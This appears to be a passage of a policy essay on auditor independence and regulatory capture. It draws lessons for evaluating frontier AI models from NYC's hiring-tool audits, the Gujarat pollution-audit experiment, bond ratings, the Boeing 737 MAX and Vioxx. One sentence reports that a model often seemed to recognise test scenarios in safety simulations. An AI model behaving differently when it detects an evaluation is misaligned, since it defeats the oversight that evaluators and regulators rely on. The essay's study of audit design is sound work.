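In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

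Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore covered the companies that had tried hardest to comply and left out those that had published no audits.

Otherwise, the agency relied mainly on complaints. Applicants rarely know enough about how an employer uses hiring software to file one, and those who tried might not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was advised to complain to the employer.

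The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The first point is weak because null compliance would hide widespread violations. The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, create its own process for finding violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt published their account on the blog of DCI Consulting Group. DCI produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and could gain customers from stricter enforcement.

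The agency may now be more willing to act. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But to prove that an employer wrongly claimed an exemption, the agency would need to know how recruiters actually use the software. It has promised to use interviews and demonstrations more, which could provide that evidence.

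### How a client can influence its auditor

Audit capture occurs when auditors serve the interests of those they audit. *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) examined this risk in the audits that the European Union was then proposing for large online platforms. New York's law leaves room for a client to influence its auditor without bribery, through its choice of auditor, the prospect of repeat business, the data it supplies and its control over the scope of the work.

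An employer can choose among auditors with very different ideas of the job. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that an independent auditor should only assess a tool and not also advise the client on fixing it. Two who held this view sold help with preparing for audits, so they refused to call themselves auditors. Others saw no conflict between auditing and advising. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor, although under the agency's guide an employer's own staff are not independent.

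Repeat business seems to be common. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 13 reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors, and almost all the successors used the same auditor as before, perhaps only because changing auditors is inconvenient. More worryingly, several auditors sold their audit clients other services, such as help managing data or complying with future laws. The two consultants who rejected the title of auditor said this work paid better than audits. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, partly for this reason. One auditor thought close contact was useful because helping clients improve their data made a better audit possible.

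Auditors also depend on data that the vendor often holds and may refuse to share, because the law places its duties on the employer. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to press it hard for the records. The auditor also said that a dishonest colleague could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the law allows audits to leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the employer discloses this.

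Some audits used data that could show almost nothing about how the tool treats real applicants. One audit in Gerchick and colleagues' collection used applicant scores generated by a random-number function. An auditor told Groves and colleagues about a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women, because half of the population is. The agency's guide forbids such guesses.

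But clients didn't always resist bad news. Some shared little data at first, then gave the auditor full access when early results showed a problem. Others first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data but eventually accepted the result, a process one auditor compared to the stages of grief.

Control over the audit's scope may matter most. The law requires auditors to examine only sex and race, so an audit can omit age and disability and still comply. Even so, one vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The employer can also avoid the audit by deciding that its tool is exempt.

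The evidence that employers captured New York's auditors is mixed, since many auditors reported unwelcome numbers about the clients that chose and paid them. Employers' control over disclosure probably did more to keep bad results from the public, because even an honest auditor can't make a client admit that the law applies or publish the report. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public collection run by the enforcing agency. That would make it harder to replace or remove a bad report unnoticed, but it wouldn't reveal audits that employers never submitted.

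New York's experience also can't show how different the audit reports would have been if someone else had hired the auditors. An experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, addressed this question directly.

### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have their compliance audited regularly. The European Commission designates these platforms, so they cannot exempt themselves from audits, as employers in New York can. But the platforms still choose their auditors. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* criticises this arrangement and the Act's failure to specify what expertise an auditor needs. The Commission later adopted more detailed rules for the audits. Under a related law, the Digital Markets Act, it can appoint outside auditors itself.

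AlgorithmWatch's *Diverse auditing ecosystem for algorithmic risks* argues for giving a larger role to "adversarial" auditors, who have less reason to please the platform because they have no contract with it. AlgorithmWatch does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the argument is sound. The drawback is that a platform has less reason to open its systems to auditors it didn't hire, who may have to work with what outsiders can see unless the law gives them more access.

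A European audit also requires more judgement from the auditor. In New York, the auditor reports a ratio and can leave readers to interpret it, while an auditor under the Digital Services Act has to conclude whether the platform met its legal duties. A negative conclusion from an auditor chosen by the platform would therefore be stronger evidence than a low impact ratio in New York against the simple view that auditors favour the companies that choose them.

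### What a bad result puts at risk

New York's auditors probably face less pressure than the evaluators of a major AI model. Their audits usually concern one employer's use of a tool, so a bad result seldom threatens a product that everyone uses. The employer can give the score less weight or return to human recruiters, while other employers keep using the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using such tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

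In the earlier calculation, a fallback made withdrawal less disruptive and the developer more willing to act. Employers can fall back on their own recruiters, although people can be biased too. The presence of a low ratio in 53% of published audits is therefore weak evidence of what auditors would report if a bad number could lead to the withdrawal of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

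The hiring tools do resemble AI models in that many employers use the same product. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different employers had posted, mostly about tools from the vendor HireVue. The reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on some of the same analyses. Sharing analyses may be lawful, since the city lets employers pool their data. When employers use the same vendor, bias in its software could affect applicants at many companies, although employers set different cut-off scores. Yet the law makes each employer responsible for its own audit and doesn't require the vendor to test the product for all of them.

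## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

From 2009 to 2011, four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ran an experiment on factory audits. They changed how some factories got their auditors, left other factories under the old system, and had independent staff measure the pollution again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

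### The old system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent their report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

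The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Even so, factories, auditors and the board all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and only skimmed them.

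### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed this type of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
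| Back-checks | None | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Random assignment prevented a factory from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one. The fee covered the cost of taking the samples and left a small profit. It came from a central pool, so the factory could not make payment depend on the result.

A back-check is a second measurement by another party to test whether the first report was true. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor. They measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Auditors knew a back-check could happen but not when.

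In the first year, inaccurate auditors faced no stated penalty. In the second, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers measure how false the ordinary reports were.

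### What the back-checks found

The clearest results are for particulates, the fine solid and liquid matter in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded it, but back-checks found that 59% did. In addition, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks.

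The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks' readings did not. If factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or the board had chosen a limit that most factories could narrowly meet, both sets of readings would have clustered there. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. Reporting a very clean factory as barely compliant doesn't help the factory, so some auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

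Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The economists' paper supports a narrower claim, because most of the fall was in water pollution and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limit also barely changed.

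The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the board. The board threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

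### What the experiment cannot separate

Every factory under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts one at a time.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations when they worked under the new one. Because the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, the study can rule out some other explanations, such as better auditors volunteering for the better-paid work. The comparison within firms is less certain when the researchers measure accuracy against the back-checks, because they have far fewer readings to compare.

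There are also hints about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution under that system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, although something else might have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they began to expect checks there too.

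Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, auditors could still win customers through a reputation for leniency. Even a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to take the samples if the fee were too low.

### Bond ratings and vehicle tests

Two other markets give separate evidence on payment and choice. The first is credit rating, in which agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings of company bonds until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970.

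Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and no different afterwards. Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, enough to lower a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

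The higher ratings look like bias, but they may have reflected better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults. Better information less easily explains why ratings rose only for the bonds with the strongest conflicts of interest, though it may also matter most for those bonds. An AI evaluator on good terms with a developer might similarly learn more and be more reluctant to publish it.

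The second market is vehicle emissions testing in New York State, where the state fixes the price but drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so with each additional competitor, a garage passed roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed.

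This was not a randomised experiment, but the details point to leniency. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, showed no such increase. The effect was concentrated in older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Drivers whose cars failed were also 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A fixed price therefore does not keep testers honest if customers can choose among them, which supports including random assignment in Gujarat's package.

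### Assigning and paying AI evaluators

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, whereas only a few organisations can test a leading AI model in depth and only a few companies build one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, but they also list the need for more auditors among the most urgent challenges.

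Random assignment would still help, even with four evaluators, because a developer that cannot choose among them cannot reward leniency with next year's audit. But it could buy other services from a lenient evaluator, hire its staff or give it early access to the next model. In a large market, whoever runs the draw can exclude every auditor with such ties. If two of the four evaluators have recently worked for the developer, whoever runs the draw must either pick from only the other two or include evaluators with a conflict of interest.

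When there are few evaluators, the same evaluators and developers are also likely to meet again. With four evaluators and one draw a year, each evaluator has a 68% chance of auditing a given developer at least once in the next four years. People who expect to meet again can trade favours without discussing it. Longer assignments would save evaluators from learning a new developer's systems every year, but would give the two sides more time to become close.

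Central payment doesn't depend on having many evaluators, so it transfers more easily to AI. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. But central payment would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators would still need companies to give them access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but its access still depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

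In Gujarat, a factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group still submitted none in a given year, although some of these had closed or were exempt. The new system did not significantly change that share. Randomly assigning AI evaluators and paying them from a central fund would likewise do little to get a developer to accept an audit it could refuse.

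### Back-checks need the same access

AI models suit back-checks better than factories do in one way. A saved model doesn't change, so a second evaluator can repeat a test on the same parameters a year later. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest people can get different readings ten days apart.

But the second evaluator needs everything the first one had, including the same version of the model, the same safeguards switched on or off, and the same view of its reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders could not run the main research model. Developers also change their products often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer would therefore have to preserve the exact version the first evaluator tested.

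Another difficulty is that back-checks would be rare, because there are few AI audits. In Gujarat, an audit team with ten factories made 30 visits a year and could expect about six back-checks at a rate of 20%. At the same rate, an evaluator that audits one AI developer a year would wait five years on average for a back-check. Repeating a random fifth of the tests in every audit would be better than repeating a fifth of the audits.

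### Behaviour is harder to measure than smoke

Unlike particulates, deception has no unit, legal limit or standard method of measurement. If a model deceives users in 3% of conversations of a certain kind, two honest evaluators who each run 200 such conversations might, by chance, find rates of 1.5% and 4.5%. If each ran 10,000, their results would usually agree to within about half a percentage point.

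Larger samples don't help if the evaluators use different prompts or define deception differently. Paying them to agree could then do harm, because both would have a reason to run the most conventional test instead of the one most likely to find a flaw. Paying for accuracy makes sense only when the back-checker repeats exactly the same test. Even then, it rewards honest reporting of a test that may be too weak to find a serious flaw.

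Unannounced checks are also less useful for AI models than for factories. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls properly for the day, and unannounced back-checks made that harder. Even if a developer gets no warning, its model may recognise a test from its content. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to do this in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Evaluators would need more realistic tests, and would have to keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them.

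AI regulators would also find it harder to use the warning sign that was clear in Gujarat, a cluster of results just below a limit. Such a cluster stands out among hundreds of factories but could easily be a coincidence among five models.

### When one adverse finding costs a fortune

The factories in the experiment were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital investment, and a slight violation seldom led to closure. An adverse finding about a major AI model could cost its developer far more. The bond ratings suggest that how much is at stake matters, since they rose only where the agency or the issuer had more to gain.

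Suppose an evaluator would lose $10 million in future income if somebody exposed a false report, and back-checks expose half of all false reports. Its expected loss from lying is $5 million, so a purely selfish evaluator would refuse any smaller bribe. If withdrawing the model would cost the developer $500 million, the developer could afford to offer far more. Most developers would never offer a bribe, but they could spend the same money on lawyers, rival experts and long disputes over a report's wording.

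Reputation provides some protection. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have stronger reasons to do good work in markets with only a few firms, but that recent US history shows this is not enough without oversight. Raising the fee wouldn't be enough either. A regulator could instead have every important result back-checked, or make the consequences of a truthful report less severe for the developer. Gujarat's board in effect took the second approach by keeping its harshest penalties for the worst violations. For AI, the equivalent would be to require a patch or a restriction for a moderate flaw and reserve withdrawal for a severe one.

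### The parts that Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie, which supported the research, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. It then introduced fixed fees and used software to assign auditors at random. By 2019 it still had no on-site back-checks, and officials were reviewing the reports themselves. 3ie suggests that limited staff and money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

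India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains. Government officials can overrule an auditor's findings if they give written reasons. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that factories may still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

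The experiment never tested random assignment and fixed fees without back-checks, so we don't know how much of the improvement Gujarat kept without them. Leaving out back-checks would be worse for AI, because random assignment protects less when there are only a few evaluators, and paying evaluators centrally doesn't give them access to a model. Back-checks keep most of their value because a second evaluator can test an identical copy of the model, if someone can make the developer supply it.

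## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator and a flaw in every aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe, whereas Gujarat's pollution board had never vouched for the factories it regulated. Less than two years after the certification, in October 2018, a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Evidence soon pointed to a design flaw in every aircraft of the type, but the FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

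### One sensor and a hidden system

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in some situations. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the older model, so that airlines would not have to pay for much retraining. The company therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down.

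The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. They could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the tail surface. Another crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before, after a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them how. That crew's captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

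The broken sensor was a fault in one aircraft, but the software on every MAX would respond to a broken sensor in the same way. Most pilots could not have known this, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's 2016 request to remove MCAS from the flight manual.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. They know the design better than an outsider would, but the manufacturer still pays them and controls their careers.

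The House committee obtained a survey that Boeing ran among these employees in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show that anyone approved something unsafe because of pressure. But the worry about reporting suggests that the FAA would not have heard about some of the pressure.

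The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, examined the arrangement in 2021. Its report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing's structure did not ensure these employees were adequately independent. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

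Boeing had withheld at least one important result. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react in about four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

### Fifteen predicted crashes

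On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It listed the warnings a faulty sensor might produce and directed pilots to follow an existing procedure for a tail surface that moves on its own. That procedure included using the two switches. An FAA manager had removed the only mention of MCAS from the draft. The agency later said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, saying that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system and that the symptoms of an MCAS failure differed from those the existing procedure was meant for. Boeing told airlines about MCAS three days after the directive, under pressure from its customers.

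In early December, FAA staff estimated the remaining risk using a standard method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that this method helps the agency decide whether aircraft are unsafe and what to do about them. The staff accounted for the emergency directive and assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. They still projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the flaw, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

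The projection covered about 30 years and a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, so it made a weaker case for grounding the fleet than it might seem to. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft in service, the estimate implies one crash for about every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. Roughly 400 aircraft flying for seven months would total about 230 such years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was around 2.5%. An official who believed that figure could reasonably have thought a directive was enough for the time being.

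The figure depended almost entirely on the assumption about pilots. If 1 in 10 pilots had failed to respond correctly, instead of 1 in 100, the chance of a crash before July would have been above 20%. The FAA had little evidence for the 1 in 100 assumption. HSToday reports that the inspector general later found the agency lacked measured data on how pilots react to unusual situations. The one highly relevant test, in which a professional test pilot had failed, was in Boeing's files.

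In November, Boeing representatives told the American Airlines pilots' union that a fix might take about six weeks. Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, before the fix was ready, bringing the total to 387.

It is unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. A review board in the agency's Seattle certification office saw it on December 11. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the House committee that he did not know its details, and the agency declined to say which senior officials knew them. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues briefed the committee's leaders and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

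### Three days in March

The second crash resembled the first. A sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off, MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes into the flight.

| Date in March 2019 | What was known | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 10 | The second new MAX in five months had crashed soon after take-off | Began gathering data |
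| Monday 11 | Press reports pointed out similarities | Told other countries that it had no data to justify action |
| Tuesday 12 | China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and others had grounded the MAX | Announced that it had found "no basis" for grounding |
| Wednesday 13 | Satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes | Grounded the fleet at 3 p.m. |

MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports the inspector general's finding that individual FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the aircraft before the agency did, because the accidents looked alike. One engineer estimated the risk at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Under the previous December's assumptions, the chance for 387 aircraft over the same 60 days would have been below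 1%.

AVweb gives reasons for caution about the headline. The engineer's analysis was preliminary, and officials were also receiving information about the aircraft's configuration that suggested MCAS might not have been involved. MCAS operates only when the wing flaps are retracted. On Wednesday morning Boeing told Bahrami that investigators had found a part from the flaps in the retracted position, and showed him that the two flight paths matched. He went straight to the acting head of the FAA and said they needed to ground the fleet.

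### Waiting for data or defending an approval

The FAA's defence is that it bases its decisions on data. Stephen Dickson, who became its head after both crashes, repeated this at a December 2019 hearing of the House Transportation Committee (2020) and said that after the Lion Air crash the agency "really didn't know" the root cause. This defence is fairly good for the three days in March. Other countries had grounded the aircraft without giving the FAA any new data, and the FAA acted within hours of seeing evidence that connected the crashes. The inspector general found that waiting for detailed data "aligned with its typical processes", although CNN (2023) reports that he also called those processes outdated.

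The FAA's argument that it needed data before grounding the MAX is much weaker for the four months between the crashes. Dickson later told the committee in writing that the FAA knew after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. By the time of the November directive, the agency had also decided that the design had to change. It therefore had data about the flaw but not about whether pilots could cope with it, and it accepted an assumption that they could. The FAA required stronger evidence to ground the MAX than to let it keep flying.

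Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, thought the agency's local offices might have become captive to Boeing. He cited the MAX's rudder controls. Fourteen FAA specialists and reviewers had wanted Boeing to move the controls or protect them better, but a single manager overruled the group. Dickson replied that such managers are experts too, and that the process is meant to encourage disagreement. Deference to Boeing is a different problem from reluctance to admit a mistake, though both would have led the FAA to leave the MAX in service.

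There is some direct evidence of the second problem. In January 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing began a review of how MCAS had won approval, so it was reviewing its own work. Its draft of February 8 identified some questionable assumptions but no violation of the rules and nothing that needed correcting. The office never finished the review, because the second crash came first. The draft may have been right about the rules. Republican members of Congress also stressed that the FAA had followed the certification process of the time, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves and Graves Statement*. But the safety of the aircraft was a much more urgent question than Boeing's compliance with the rules, and an office with its own approval to defend had a reason to concentrate on compliance.

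Other facts don't fit this explanation well. During most of the MAX's certification, Bahrami worked for an aerospace trade association whose members included Boeing. He rejoined the FAA four months after the approval, so he had no decision of his own to protect. But the engineers who called for a grounding in March worked in Seattle, where the FAA had handled much of the certification. A regulator's staff don't all share its institutional interest, and people can defend a decision they had no part in.

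A simpler explanation is that Boeing and the FAA both mistakenly expected pilots to be the backup if MCAS failed. Bahrami told the committee that what the FAA learned after the first crash raised no serious red flags for him, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. People who expected pilots to intervene would naturally blame the crew and the airline for the crash. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, still put much of the blame on training standards abroad, though he accepted that the Ethiopian pilots had been overwhelmed. John Cox, an accident investigator, told the same hearing that some European and North American pilots had also struggled in informal simulator tests.

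The belief and the institutional interest probably reinforced each other. People accept a convenient assumption more easily when rejecting it would mean admitting a mistake, and nobody outside the certification system had the job of testing this one. The committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture", but Republicans called the staff's report partisan, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports. The timeline and the documents support the narrower conclusion that the FAA required less proof to keep the aircraft in service than to withdraw it.

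### After the grounding

The MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. Before clearing it to fly again in November 2020, the FAA checked the design changes against its rules itself instead of delegating that work to Boeing's employees. Congress then passed a law that limited delegation and required closer oversight of it. However, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction time to an MCAS failure, a figure that had been wrong before.

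In 2023 the inspector general asked the FAA to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and to review the risk limits in its method. The FAA agreed to both. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories was still not effective.

The FAA has acted faster since. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. The agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). This decision was easier than the one in 2018 because the danger was obvious, inspectors could check each aircraft, and the fault was in how Boeing had built the aircraft, not in a design the FAA had approved.

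A less obvious design problem involves a device in the MAX's engines that limits vibration after a bird strike. In 2023 it twice let oil smoke into an aircraft. One FAA team wanted all MAX operators to change their take-off procedures until a permanent fix was ready. A review board with the final say refused, partly because the change could add to pilots' workload and create new risks. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the FAA's accident investigators thought the risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement". Airlines may not finish installing the fix until mid-2028.

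The board may have been right, since both flights landed safely and nobody had reported another case by January 2026. The inspector general accepted that the FAA had followed its policy but found that the board had not addressed all the investigators' concerns. So the agency was still judging, with limited data, whether pilots could manage a known flaw for several years.

### Vioxx and the office that approved it

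The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar charge over the painkiller Vioxx, which it had approved in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among patients on an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer of Vioxx, argued that the older drug might protect the heart, and the FDA did not add the finding to Vioxx's label until 2002. Merck voluntarily withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx than with a placebo.

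David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, testified to the Senate Finance Committee that November. He estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and said his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about the drug. He blamed the agency's structure, because the office that approved new drugs also decided whether to act against them later. He called this an inherent conflict of interest.

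Sandra Kweder, a senior official in that office, told the same hearing that the FDA had worked hard to study the risk and warn doctors as the evidence developed. The agency also complained that Graham had not followed its internal review procedures. His estimate applied risks found in studies to millions of users, so the true number could be quite different. His point about structure doesn't depend on that estimate. Graham's office could advise the approving office but not overrule it, much as the FAA's accident investigators could not overrule the review board.

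### Are the worst flaws recalled sooner?

These cases might be exceptions, since regulators and companies also recall many products promptly and without scandal. In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) looked for a general pattern among US carmakers. They found that carmakers took longer to recall cars with more severe problems.

Pressure is one possible reason, because a severe problem tends to bring a more expensive recall, more lawsuits and more damage to the brand. But severe problems may also be harder to diagnose and repair, so even a careful company would take longer over them. The study cannot fully separate the two explanations. It also found that investors punished companies for delay, so waiting did not necessarily serve shareholders. Managers may delay anyway if they hope the problem will turn out to be minor.

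### What differs for AI

A developer can switch off an AI model everywhere from one place, as Anthropic did within five hours of the US government's letter about Fable 5. The FAA could ground aircraft just as quickly, but only those operated by US airlines or in US territory, and Boeing then needed 20 months to get a repair approved. A developer can also restore a model within hours if the finding proves false. A pause of a few days is therefore much less disruptive for an AI model than for an airliner, and weaker evidence should justify it. Because withdrawal is so easy, it is also more tempting to order one on poor evidence.

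Few governments approve AI models before release, so most AI regulators have no approval to defend and avoid the conflict of interest that Graham described. Developers approve their own models instead. If the staff who cleared a model for release later assess the evidence against it, they are in the same position as the FAA office that reviewed its own work on MCAS, and they also work for the company that sells the product.

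AI developers also rely on people as a backup. OpenAI, for example, asks ChatGPT users to review some of an agent's actions before it continues. Whether this makes a flawed agent safe enough to keep in use depends on how often users notice harmful actions, just as the safety of the MAX depended on how often pilots recognised an MCAS failure. A developer can test this by showing ordinary users harmful actions and counting how many they approve.

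## Laws that can force a withdrawal or protect those who report a flaw

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because US law lets it stop unsafe aircraft from flying. Only the European Union has a comparable power written for AI models, in force since August 2026. The US government has used export rules instead. California requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York will soon do the same. Several plaintiffs have asked courts to go further.

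| Route | Status in early December 2026 | Who acts | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 | In force, with only information requests so far | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| US export controls | In force, used in June | Commerce Department | Nothing in public |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | State attorney general, through a court | That the developer broke the Act's rules on disclosure and reporting |
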